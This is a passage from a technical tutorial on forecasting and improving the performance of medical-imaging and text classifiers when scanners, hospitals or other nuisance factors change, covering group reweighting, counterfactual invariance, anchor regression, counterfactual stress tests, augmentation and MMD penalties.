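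These scores describe features, and a predictor built on those features may not use the signature. Of the seven models Ebbert and Della Corte tested, HistoEncoder had the features that best identified the slide (90.3% accuracy, where chance is 11.1%), yet it also had the best accuracy on new slides, 59.7%. This is weak evidence because the study had only nine slides. Grisi and colleagues tested the link more thoroughly by training classifiers on data in which the centre increasingly predicted the label. Models with higher typical CRoMa scores lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.93 for centres in the training data and between 0.64 and 0.85 for new ones. A low score is therefore a good reason to test the final predictor carefully, especially if hospital and diagnosis are linked in its training data.

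Centres also differ in staining, scanning, surgical technique and patients. A poor score could come from any of these differences, so it cannot replace a separate test for each entry on the list.

### Tests for the pneumonia list

For the X-ray predictor, the entries that it should ignore call for different tests.

| Entry | Test | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Image processing | Process the same raw exposures with each software version | Hospitals may not keep the raw data |
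| Side markers and printed text | Mask them, or swap them between hospitals | Other parts of the image also identify the hospital |
| Tilt, rotation and cropping | Edit the image within the range found in the hospital's archive | Cropping can remove part of a lung |
| Scanner | Compare predictions by scanner among patients with the same diagnosis and severity, then use counterfactual images | Unrecorded severity misleads both tests |
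| View position | The same comparison as for the scanner | A simple edit cannot turn a front-to-back view into a back-to-front one |
| Tubes and drains | Label them by hand, then compare patients with the same diagnosis with and without them | Treatment may already have changed how the lungs look |

Two tests of the same invariance may disagree. If the predictor passes the comparison within each diagnosis but its predictions often flip on counterfactual images, then either it depends on the scanner in a way that averages out across patients, or the generator changed more than the scanner. Using the generator to recreate each image as if from its original scanner helps show which, since nothing should change. If predictions flip almost as often on these images, the generator is the more likely cause.

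## Predicting performance under each change

A flip rate measures how often a predictor's decisions depend on the scanner, but a hospital considering the predictor wants to know how many patients it will misclassify. The analyst can often forecast this from existing labelled test cases, before seeing any images from the new hospital.

### Reweighting the groups

The analyst sorts the labelled test cases into groups by diagnosis and nuisance value, such as "pneumonia, portable machine", and measures the predictor's error in each group. The next step is to estimate what share of the new hospital's patients will fall into each group. The forecast is then

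error at the new hospital = Σ (new share of group (y, z)) × (error measured in group (y, z))

where the sum runs over all the groups. To see why, write the error as an average over groups of the average loss within each group:

error = Σ P(y, z) × ∫ loss(f(x), y) P(x | y, z) dx

The integral is the group's error. It depends on the predictor and on P(X | Y, Z), the distribution of images in that group. If this distribution is the same at both hospitals for every group, each group's error is the same too, and only the shares P(y, z) change.

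In a made-up example, half the patients have pneumonia, and half are X-rayed on a portable machine rather than a fixed one. Agreeing cases are sick patients X-rayed on the portable machine and healthy patients X-rayed on the fixed one. The rest are conflicting cases. A shortcut predictor, which has learned to use which scanner took the image, is right on 95% of the agreeing cases and 60% of the conflicting ones, while an invariant predictor is right on 82% of each.

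| Patients whose scanner and disease agree | Accuracy of the shortcut predictor | Accuracy of the invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.5% | 82% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 82% |
| 10% | 63.5% | 82% |

The shortcut predictor's 91.5% accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60. The two predictors are equally accurate when 95a + 60(1 − a) = 82, which gives an agreement a of about 63%. A developer whose test data have 90% agreement, like the training data, would choose the shortcut predictor, but it would be the less accurate of the two at any hospital with agreement below 63%.

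*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) points out that when distributions differ only in how the nuisance relates to the label, the best predictor for one can do worse on another than a guess made without any input. Veitch and colleagues saw this when they trained ordinary predictors to judge from a product review's text whether readers would find it helpful. In the training data, positive reviews were mostly unhelpful and negative ones mostly helpful, so sentiment and helpfulness agreed in 30% of cases. On test data with 80% agreement, the predictors were less accurate than chance.

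With two kinds of case, the change in accuracy is the change in one kind's share multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the two. Going from 90% to 50% agreement lowers the shortcut predictor's accuracy by 0.4 × 35 = 14 points. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves a version for any number of groups. The effect depends on how far the shares move, how much the groups' errors differ, and whether the shift is towards the groups with more errors. If every group has the same error, changing the shares has no effect. This helps rank the entries on the list, because an entry is a threat only if the gap and the plausible change in shares are both large.

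In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well the strength of a shift predicts performance. They trained text classifiers on data from two sources, with positive labels about four times as common in one source as in the other. They then built test sets in which this ratio ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. On three datasets, a linear function of the logarithm of the ratio explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in the accuracy of the worst-performing group. Accuracy on data like the training data poorly predicted accuracy once the association between source and label had reversed.

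Tan and colleagues advise fitting such a line before use and then tracking the ratio in incoming data, which requires a diagnosis for at least some new cases. Because they made their test sets by resampling, the texts within each group stayed the same by design. The result therefore supports the arithmetic but can't show whether groups stay the same from one hospital to the next.

### When the group errors carry over

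The analyst can use the causal graph to judge whether P(X | Y, Z) is stable. In an anticausal task, the disease Y and the scanner Z together produce the image X. A common cause, such as the patient's department, may link disease and scanner, but it affects the image only through them. The mix of departments can therefore differ between hospitals without changing how images look for a given disease status and scanner.

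Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, write this family of distributions as

P(X | X\*, Z) × P(X\* | Y) × P(Y) × P_new(Z | Y)

Here X\* is the part of the image that shows the disease. Only the last factor changes between hospitals. Makar and colleagues also keep the prevalence P(Y) fixed, but the group forecast doesn't depend on this because a new prevalence changes only the groups' shares.

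The group errors also carry over, in both causal and anticausal tasks, if the datasets differ only because curators selected cases by label and nuisance value. This is because the images in each group are then a random sample of that group. If the curators also discard blurred images, the sample is no longer random.

The forecast fails in a causal task with confounding. In the product reviews example, product type is the common cause of votes and sentiment. Suppose half of all reviews are well written, regardless of product or sentiment, and the chance of getting many helpful votes is as follows.

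| | Well written | Badly written |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 90% | 70% |
| Clothes | 50% | 10% |

Among cheerful reviews with many votes, 59% are well written if 80% of cheerful reviews are about books, and 73% are if only 20% are about books. A predictor that recognises 90% of the well-written reviews in this group and 40% of the badly written ones would be right on 69% of the group with the first mix of products and 76% with the second. A forecast that assumed the group's error stayed the same when the mix changed would be wrong by 7 points, even if the analyst had measured that error perfectly. If the data include the product type, the analyst can fix this by measuring the error for books and clothes separately and weighting those errors by the new mix.

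Researchers make this stability assumption in stronger and weaker forms. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) assumes that only the sizes of the groups change and that everything within a group stays the same, including how common the disease is. If a new hospital differs from the old one only in its mix of ages, this assumption holds, and the analyst needs just one error rate per age band. In *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) assume only that symptoms look the same among patients of the same age group and disease status, so age and disease may occur together in any new proportions.

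*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) gives the condition under which weighting by some variable makes a comparison between groups of patients exact. The predictor's score and the label must be jointly independent of the group given that variable. This condition involves the score, not every detail of the image. If weighting one group to match the other does not reproduce the other group's actual performance, the condition does not hold.

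An analyst with data from two hospitals can run the same check. They would weight the group errors from Mount Sinai by the group shares at NIH, then compare the result with the actual error at NIH to see whether anything other than the shares differs. Severity is likely to differ, so the analyst should also split the groups by severity if the data include it.

A predictor's forecast accuracy may be lower at the new hospital because the patients there are harder to diagnose, rather than because the predictor is at fault. In their simulations, Blaas and colleagues distinguish these causes by comparing each predictor with an ideal one built for the new mix of patients. An analyst can approximate this comparison by training a second predictor on cases weighted to match that mix. If the second predictor does no better on the new mix, retraining for it won't help.

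### Where the shares come from and how precise the forecast is

The forecast depends on how often the new hospital uses each scanner for patients with and without pneumonia, but its equipment log records only overall use. The analyst can roughly estimate these rates from a few hundred past cases with confirmed diagnoses. Without diagnoses, the analyst can use the method of Cheng and colleagues, first fitting a model of the disease on the old hospital's labelled cases, then reweighting those cases to resemble the new hospital's unlabelled cases as closely as possible, with weights that depend only on group and diagnosis.

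The method works only if no combination of features makes the diagnosis certain in the old data and if the symptoms carry information about the disease in enough of the groups. Cheng and colleagues tested it on simulated data and a partly artificial set of bird photographs, so a range is safer for a hospital. If agreement between scanner and disease could be from 40% to 70%, the shortcut predictor's forecast performance is 74% to 84.5%.

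The number of test cases in each group also limits the precision. Suppose the analyst has 2,000 test cases with 90% agreement, so 1,800 agree and 200 conflict. The standard error of the forecast is

√( Σ share² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases )

At 10% agreement, the standard error is √(0.9² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.1² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 1800), or about 3.1 points, so the 63.5% forecast is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The uncertainty is about 3.4 points at 50% agreement and 1.1 points at 90%. The forecast is least precise for the biggest shifts because they give the most weight to cases that are rare in the test data. At 10% agreement, each conflicting case counts nine times as much as it would in an ordinary average. Halving the 6 points would take about 800 conflicting cases instead of 200, so a team with a limited labelling budget should label more conflicting cases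 rather than more cases at random.

The formula gives no forecast for a group with no test cases. Makar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every combination of label and nuisance value can occur in the training data. When the data and the causal diagram don't determine the error in a new setting, as with a missing group, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) computes the range of errors consistent with both, including the worst case. The range may be wide, but it is more useful to a hospital than a precise figure based on an implausible assumption.

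Many medical studies report AUC, which needs a slightly different calculation because it compares pairs of patients. Write AUC(z, z′) for the chance that a sick patient with nuisance value z gets a higher score than a healthy patient with value z′. Then

new AUC = Σ P_new(z | sick) × P_new(z′ | healthy) × AUC(z, z′)

Suppose a predictor partly recognises which hospital a patient comes from. Its AUC is 0.80 when it compares a sick and a healthy patient from the same hospital, 0.99 when the sick patient is from hospital A and the healthy one from B, and 0.20 the other way round. If 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones come from A, the overall AUC is 0.95. It falls to 0.70 if half of each group comes from A, and to 0.32 if 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy do. Zech and colleagues' pooled AUC of 0.931 is an example of the first case, where sick patients are more likely than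 healthy ones to come from a particular hospital.

### Invariance does not fix prevalence

An invariant predictor's performance can still depend on how common the disease is. Suppose the invariant predictor in the example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84%, so it catches 80% of patients with pneumonia and clears 84% of those without. At a prevalence of 50%, 83% of its alarms are correct. At 5%, a thousand patients include 50 with pneumonia, of whom it catches 40, and 950 without, of whom it wrongly flags 152. Only 40 of its 192 alarms, or 21%, are correct. Its accuracy rises slightly, from 82% to 83.8%, so an analyst who forecasts only accuracy would miss the fall in the share of correct alarms.

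Prevalence and the link between pneumonia and the scanner usually change together, and the group forecast accounts for both. Suppose 10% of the new hospital's patients have pneumonia, and the hospital uses the portable machine for 60% of them and 30% of the others.

| Group | Share of patients | Shortcut predictor right | Invariant predictor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable | 6% | 95% | 80% |
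| Pneumonia, fixed | 4% | 60% | 80% |
| Healthy, portable | 27% | 60% | 84% |
| Healthy, fixed | 63% | 95% | 84% |
| All patients | 100% | 84% | 84% |

The two predictors are about equally accurate overall. Their sensitivities are close, at 81% and 80%, as are the shares of their alarms that are correct, at 37% and 36%. But the shortcut predictor misses 40% of pneumonia patients X-rayed on the fixed machine, while the invariant one misses 20%. Those patients are mostly outpatients whom nobody yet suspects of being very ill, so the hospital has good reason to prefer the invariant predictor. A forecast should always include performance for each group as well as overall.

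### What Veitch and colleagues prove about the best invariant predictor

The group forecast compares predictors that already exist. Veitch and colleagues address a different problem, which is whether a developer who has only the training data can find the invariant predictor that will be best elsewhere. They call two distributions causally compatible if three things are true:

- Both follow the same causal graph.
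- The label is equally common in both.
- They differ only in the distribution of the common cause of Y and Z, in the rule by which cases enter the dataset, or in both.

Let f\* be the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest average loss in the training distribution, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. Theorem 4.2 states that f\* also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors in any causally compatible distribution, provided that one of these conditions holds:

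1. The task is anticausal.
2. The task is causal, there is no confounding (though there may be selection), and the association between Y and Z is purely spurious, so that only Z and W (the part of the input that Z does not influence) carry information about the label.
3. The task is causal, there is no selection (though there may be confounding), the association is purely spurious, and the effect of W is additive. That is, Y = g(W) + h(U) + noise, where U is the common cause and the noise averages zero at every value of W.

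An invariant predictor can use only W, and for both losses the best prediction from W is the average label at each value of W. In an anticausal task, Bayes' rule gives this average from P(W | Y) and P(Y), which are the same in all compatible distributions. The same argument applies under condition 2. Under condition 3, the average label given W is g(W) plus the average of h(U). Since each label is equally common in both distributions, the average of h(U) must also be the same.

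The review example shows why condition 3 includes additivity. Good writing raises the chance of many votes by 20 percentage points for books and by 40 for clothes. The best prediction from the writing alone therefore depends on the mix of products, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

Theorem 4.2 covers only comparisons among invariant predictors. The shortcut predictor is still better at 90% agreement. Jiang and Veitch (2022) note in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that the best invariant predictor is unlikely to be the best predictor in any particular setting, because it leaves out information that may be very useful there.

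The theorem also establishes which predictor is best, but not how well it will perform. Under conditions 1 and 2, the predictor's loss stays the same too, because its predictions depend only on W, and W and the label have the same joint distribution everywhere. Under condition 3, the loss can change, because votes spread more widely around the prediction when the mix of products is more varied.

Equal prevalence is the hardest requirement to meet in medicine. Blaas and colleagues call it unrealistic, since an older population will have more heart disease. In an anticausal task, however, P(W | Y) stays the same when prevalence changes, so simply correcting the predicted odds for the new prevalence turns f\* into the best invariant predictor at that prevalence. Jiang and Veitch also expect invariance to help when prevalence changes, because it removes the unstable features, and their experiments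 support this.

Theorem 4.4 gives conditions under which f\* has the best worst-case performance across all distributions compatible with the training one. This is useful when a developer knows only that the new distribution will be compatible. The conditions of Theorem 4.2 must hold, and the association must be purely spurious, even in an anticausal task. The data must also have overlap, meaning that Y and Z are discrete and every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

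Given overlap, any predictor that beats f\* by using the scanner where scanner and disease agree will do worse than f\* in some compatible distribution where they conflict. Overlap matters because, if a scanner had imaged only sick patients, no new way of selecting cases could produce a healthy patient on it, so treating that scanner as a sign of disease would never make a predictor less accurate.

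When the association isn't purely spurious, the invariant predictor f\* can be a poor choice even if judged by worst-case performance. Suppose a sure sign of pneumonia shows only on the newest scanner. An invariant predictor has to ignore that sign, but a predictor that uses it does better at every hospital with such a scanner and no worse elsewhere.

### When the shift has limits

The worst case in Theorem 4.4 includes hospitals that send healthy patients to the bedside machine and sick ones to the standing one, which few hospitals do. If the analyst is confident that agreement will lie between 70% and 90%, the shortcut predictor is right in at least 84.5% of cases, against 82% for the invariant one. Its errors still fall on the conflicting cases, which may be reason enough to reject it despite its higher accuracy.

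Often the best choice is to rely on the unstable information a little. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, study this for linear models. A hidden variable A, such as smoking, affects both a patient's current health X and a later outcome Y, and the range of smoking habits differs between places. Here is a version with simple numbers, where each noise term has variance 1:

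- X = A + noise
- Y = X + A + noise

We predict Y as γX. If A has variance v, the mean squared error is (2 − γ)²v + (1 − γ)² + 1. In the training data, v is 1.

| γ | Error at v = 1 | Error at v = 3 | Error at v = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, the best for the training data | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 1.75, a compromise | 1.63 | 1.75 | 2.13 |
| 2, fully invariant to A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If v could be anything, γ = 2 is the safe choice. If v will not exceed 3, γ = 1.75 has a worst error of 1.75, compared with 2 for the other two. The compromise, γ = 1.75, comes from anchor regression, an earlier method that adds a penalty to the ordinary squared error when the average error varies with A. A larger penalty protects against a wider range of v.

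Analysts usually have only a noisy stand-in for A, such as patients' reports of their smoking. Oberst and colleagues prove that using one stand-in protects against a smaller range than intended. If half the stand-in's variance is noise, a penalty meant to cover v up to 3 covers only v up to 2. Analysts can't tell from the data how noisy the stand-in is, so they can't simply correct for this. Two stand-ins with independent noise solve the problem, because whatever they have in common must come from A. The proof assumes that all the relationships are linear and that both stand-ins reflect every way in which A can vary.

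Oberst and colleagues tested the idea by predicting air pollution from the weather in five Chinese cities. They trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, which gave 20 combinations of city and season, and used temperature as the stand-in. In 11 of the 20, tuning on the training seasons set the penalty to zero, which is ordinary regression. In the other nine, the average squared error was 0.537 for ordinary regression, 0.531 with the penalty, and 0.525 with a version that also had the mean and variance of temperature in the test season. These gains are small, but even in its worst combination, this last version was only 0.001 worse than ordinary regression.

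An analyst who can't retrain a purchased predictor can still search for the plausible shift that would hurt its performance most. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes how, and one of its examples is a predictor that uses laboratory tests. A doctor's decision to order a test suggests that the patient is ill, but testing habits differ between hospitals. A predictor that ignored everything to do with tests would be invariant to those habits, but it would lose useful results. If the search put no limit on the shift, the worst case would be a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is absurd.

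Thams and colleagues therefore limit how far the log-odds of ordering a test can move. In their simulation, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the log-odds can move by up to 2 for everybody, the testing rate can be anywhere from 27% to 95% for sick patients and from 5% to 73% for healthy ones. The predictor's loss fell slightly when testing became a little more common and rose when it became much more common. Reducing testing raised the loss more than increasing it did.

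To find the worst shift within the limits, the analyst could reweight the test cases for many possible shifts and pick the one with the highest loss. The trouble is that the weights become large and the estimates noisy, so the search tends to pick a shift that only looks bad by chance. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss with a curve around the training data:

new loss ≈ current loss + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

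where δ is the size of the shift. They estimate the slope and curvature from how the predictor's loss varies with the shifting variable in the existing data. For a change in testing rates, the slope is positive if errors are more common among tested patients than among untested patients with the same disease status.

They compared the two approaches on computer-generated faces, using a classifier that predicted gender and 31 possible changes in how attributes such as baldness and lipstick occur together. The classifier's accuracy was 91.2%. With the curve, they found shifts that lowered it to 87.4% on average, compared with a forecast of 86.3%. With reweighting, they found milder shifts that lowered it to 88.9%, compared with a forecast of 82.1%. An analyst who makes a dozen noisy forecasts and reports the worst one risks overestimating the drop in accuracy in the same way.

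The curve is an approximation that works best for small shifts. It covers only changes in how recorded attributes go together, not changes in how images with the same attributes look. Thams and colleagues warn that leaving out a shift that matters will make the worst case look milder than it is.

### Forecasting performance on another scanner

Reweighting cannot help when the labelled test data has no cases from a scanner the new hospital uses. The analyst can instead generate counterfactual images of the existing test cases, as the new scanner would have produced them, and run the predictor on those. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether this predicts the real change in performance.

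They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on PadChest X-rays and to grade breast density into four categories on EMBED mammograms. On PadChest, each classifier was trained only on images from one scanner maker (Philips or IDC), one recorded sex, or one combination of the two. On EMBED, they trained every classifier on images from one scanner model, the Selenia Dimensions, and used three other models as the new scanners. Three network designs and three random starts gave 18 classifiers for each single change on PadChest, 36 for the combined changes and nine on EMBED.

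Patients imaged on a new scanner may be older or sicker than those imaged on the old one, which would change the results even if the images looked the same. Stammel and colleagues therefore sampled the real images from the new scanner to match the original test set in pneumonia status and age group, or in breast density for the mammograms. The matched set for IDC had 2,542 images, of which 153 showed pneumonia. They gave the generated sets the same size and mix of labels.

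They then measured how much each classifier's performance changed on generated images and on real ones. On PadChest they used average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct across all thresholds, and on EMBED they used AUC. For comparison, they also forecast the change by applying five simple edits to the original images: gamma (a brightness curve), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

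| Change | Correlation with the real change, generated images | Correlation with the real change, best simple edit | Direction of the change forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower than 0.69 | 96% |

The average precision of chest X-ray classifiers fell when they moved to Philips images and rose when they moved to IDC images. The generated images showed both changes, but the simple edits did not. For Philips, the forecast from the generated images was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best edit. For IDC, it was off by 0.032, about the same as blurring the images (0.031).

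On mammograms, the forecasts usually had the right direction but underestimated the loss. Forecasts from the generated images were worst for the Senograph 2000D, where they were off from the real change in AUC by 0.031 on average, hardly better than the best edit's 0.033. They were much more accurate than the best edit for the Clearview CSm (an error of 0.003 against 0.013) and slightly less accurate for the Lorad Selenia (0.007 against 0.004).

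The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because it pools nine classifiers that moved to Philips and got worse with nine that moved to IDC and got better. A forecast that got only those two directions right would already correlate well. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.49 for the scanner change. Forecasts that separated the two directions perfectly but ranked the nine classifiers within each at random would have a τ of about 0.53 on average.

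The scanner result is therefore good evidence that the method can predict whether a new scanner will improve or worsen performance, but weak evidence that it can pick the best of several similar classifiers. For the change of sex, τ was 0.70, which suggests some ability to rank classifiers. Stammel and colleagues give the correlations without significance tests because the same designs and test images appear many times in each comparison.

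The generator learned from images taken on every scanner in the experiment, including those that were new to the classifiers, but not from the test patients' images or any diagnoses. A hospital that wants such a forecast for its own scanner therefore needs a good number of images from it, but can skip the expensive work of labelling them. The method cannot forecast performance on a scanner that nobody has used yet.

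The forecasts also depend on the causal graph. Stammel and colleagues assumed that scanner and recorded sex both influence the image but are otherwise unrelated. The generator may treat any difference between the two makers' images as an effect of the scanner, including the "R" marker that Pedersen and colleagues noticed on one maker's PadChest images. This probably improves the forecast within PadChest, where the marker does come with the scanner, but it would worsen the forecast at a hospital that has the same scanner and a different marker.

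Matching removed any difference in pneumonia rates and ages, so these forecasts cover only changes in how the images look. To forecast performance at a real hospital, the analyst could measure the predictor's error on generated images separately for patients with and without pneumonia, then combine the two errors in the group formula using the hospital's own share of each group. Stammel and colleagues do not claim that generated images predict performance exactly, so the analyst should report a range and widen it for scanners unlike those in the study.

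## Training a model to ignore the listed changes

If the forecasts show that a predictor would do too badly at the new hospital, the developer can train another one that relies less on the listed variables. Ordinary training keeps any shortcut that lowers the average error, so the developer has to change either the training data or the quantity that training minimises.

| What the developer has | Method | Entries on the pneumonia list |
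|---|---|---|
| A rule that simulates the change | Data augmentation | Image processing, tilt, side markers |
| A record of Z for each training image | Weighting or a penalty | Scanner, view position, and tubes once somebody has labelled them |
| A generator that can change Z | Counterfactual images | Scanner, view position |
| A pretrained model and matched pairs of images | Fine-tuning | Image processing, if the hospital keeps raw exposures |

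### Simulating the change

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels. The emergency department at Mount Sinai stored its images with inverted colours. Its patients had pneumonia less often than those on the wards, so a model could use the inversion to help predict the diagnosis. If the developer inverts a random half of all the training images, the colours no longer depend on the department, and the model can no longer lower its error by relying on them.

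An alteration that is too mild leaves the shortcut in place. Suppose the average brightness is about 100 for images from scanner A and 120 for images from scanner B. Random shifts of up to 5 give ranges of about 95 to 105 and 115 to 125, so a network can still tell the scanners apart. Shifts of up to 50 put about 80% of images where the ranges overlap. Setting every image to the same average brightness removes this difference, but leaves any differences in noise or sharpness.

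Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, explain when such edits are enough. They assume that the label depends on the input only through a causal feature g(X), such as the shape of the animal in a photograph, and some independent noise:

Y = m(g(X), noise)

The feature g and the rule m are the same everywhere, but everything else about the images may differ, including the background. A causal invariant transformation is an edit T that leaves the feature unchanged, so g(T(X)) = g(X). A developer can know some of these edits without being able to write down g. For example, flipping a photograph of a camel doesn't change the camel's shape.

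Wang and colleagues prove that if the developer has every such transformation, the best predictors based on the causal feature are among those with the lowest worst-case loss over all transformed versions of the training data. These predictors also have the lowest worst-case loss across all settings that follow the same rule, even though the data came from only one source. The full set of transformations would include replacing desert with grass, so a predictor that recognised camels by the sand would do badly on some version of the data.

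No developer has the complete set of irrelevant edits, but Wang and colleagues show that a suitable subset is sufficient. A few edits can be enough partly because edits combine. If rotating an image by one degree never changes a predictor's answer, rotating it by two or ten degrees won't either. But rotations cannot change the background, so the subset has to cover each kind of irrelevant variation, and the list of changes is a good place to find those kinds.

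Wang and colleagues also add a penalty to the training loss for any difference between f(X) and f(T(X)). Plain augmentation only trains the predictor to get both versions right, whereas the penalty trains it to give both the same answer, which is counterfactual invariance to whatever T changes. Their theory fits causal tasks best. In diagnosis, the probability of pneumonia for the same lungs changes with prevalence, so the developer still has to correct for prevalence.

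Augmentation does harm when an edit removes signs of the label, because the edited copy keeps the old label. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, for example, although Wang and colleagues give rotation as a safe edit for handwritten digits. On chest X-rays, heavy blurring can hide a faint patch, and cropping can cut off the base of the lung, where fluid collects. A copy labelled "effusion" that shows no fluid pushes the predictor to rely on other features, perhaps a tube. Flipping an X-ray left to right preserves the label "pneumonia" but not "pneumonia in the left lung". In stained tissue, colour can help with the diagnosis, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* warns that adjusting it may suppress useful information.

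A radiologist can check the strength of an edit by labelling a sample of altered images without seeing the originals. If her labels often differ from the original labels, the edit is too strong.

### Weighting the training cases

No simple edit turns a bedside X-ray into a standing one. If the training data record the view or the scanner, the developer can instead weight the cases so that the variable no longer predicts the label. Makar and colleagues give each case the weight

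weight(y, z) = P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z)

The numerator is the share of cases the group would have if the label and the nuisance variable were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Take the earlier example in which half the patients have pneumonia, half have a portable X-ray, and scanner and disease agree in 90% of cases. Each of the two agreeing groups makes up 45% of the data and gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or 0.56. Each conflicting group makes up 5% and gets a weight of 5. In the weighted data, half the patients on each scanner have pneumonia, so knowing the scanner doesn't help predict the disease.

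Weighting reduces precision. In a training set of 2,000 cases, the 200 conflicting cases get half of the total weight, so an average over the weighted data is about as precise as one over 720 equally weighted cases.

Weighting also may not be enough to stop a large network from using the scanner to make predictions. Once the network fits nearly every training case, little error remains to be weighted, so it may keep any shortcut it has learned. Makar and colleagues therefore combine the weights with a penalty on differences between the features of images from the two scanners.

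### Penalising differences between scanners

Their penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It relies on a similarity function k(a, b) that equals 1 when a and b are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If a and a′ are predictions for patients on scanner A, and b and b′ are predictions for patients on scanner B, then

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

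With a suitable k, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose two patients on scanner A get predictions of 0.2 and 0.8, and two on scanner B both get 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so comparing them would show no difference. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/0.18), the average similarity is 0.568 within A, 1 within B and 0.607 between them, counting each prediction's similarity to itself. MMD² is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, or 0.354.

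Veitch and colleagues define two penalties for a label and a nuisance variable that each have two values:

- marginal penalty = MMD between the predictions for Z = 0 and those for Z = 1
- conditional penalty = MMD between the same two groups among cases with Y = 0, plus the MMD among cases with Y = 1

Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty, where a larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

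The choice between the marginal and conditional penalties follows from the independence conditions used for testing. The marginal penalty suits a causal task in which confounding links Z to the label. The conditional penalty suits an anticausal task, or a causal one in which selection creates the link. The pneumonia predictor therefore needs the conditional penalty. Pneumonia rates differ between departments, so the marginal penalty would penalize even an invariant predictor. In Makar and colleagues' weighted data, scanner and disease are independent, so the simpler marginal penalty is correct.

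The developer usually computes the penalty on each small batch of training examples, which is difficult for rare diseases. At NIH's pneumonia rate of 1.2%, a batch of 64 images contains fewer than one pneumonia case on average. The developer can fill each batch with a fixed number of examples from every group, then correct the predicted probabilities for prevalence.

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on text, using the language model BERT. In their first experiment, the model predicted the score of a clothing review, and marked words such as "thexxxxx" revealed the value of Z. The task is anticausal, because people write a review to explain their score. After training, the researchers reversed the marking in each test review. The predicted label changed for 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and for 2.8% at best with the marginal one. A strong enough marginal penalty could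 also make the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy on ordinary reviews then became very low.

The second experiment used real reviews, with sentiment as Z, and swapped their positive and negative adjectives. The task was to predict whether a review was about clothing, which is also anticausal. A model trained with the marginal penalty was more sensitive to the swaps than one trained without a penalty. Clothing was more common among reviews of one sentiment in the training data, so a model that ignored sentiment would have had different average predictions for positive and negative reviews. To make the averages equal, a model has to use sentiment to offset this difference, which probably explains the result.

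The matching penalty also made the models more accurate when the link between sentiment and label changed, but somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

The third experiment used pairs of sentences in which the second contradicts the first, follows from it or is unrelated to it. In this dataset, contradictions contain words such as "not" unusually often. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy for the worst-performing combination of label and negation, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training.

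### A larger comparison of methods

These experiments support the theory, but they compare the two penalties only with each other and with ordinary training. In May 2026, Tan and colleagues used their DeconDTN-Toolkit to compare 17 methods with ordinary training on three text datasets. The tasks were to find mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, predict patients' deaths from hospital notes, and detect hate speech. The training data linked source and label as strongly as in their forecasting experiment, and the main test reversed the link. The table shows accuracy for the worst-performing combination of source and label.

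| Method | Drug abuse | Death | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Repeating cases from rare groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Discarding cases from common groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial training within each label | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Repeating and discarding cases serve the same purpose as Makar and colleagues' weights and, on average, beat every more complicated method. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the source from the predictor's features, while the predictor learns features that make this impossible.

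The poor result for MMD doesn't refute Veitch and colleagues. The toolkit's version comes from research on training with several sources, and it compares the sources without regard to the label, much like the marginal penalty. Tan and colleagues' own analysis calls for a comparison within each label. However, the adversarial method made that comparison and still did no better than ordinary training. The results support Makar and colleagues' weights, but the toolkit doesn't include their combination of weights and a penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding a penalty helps.

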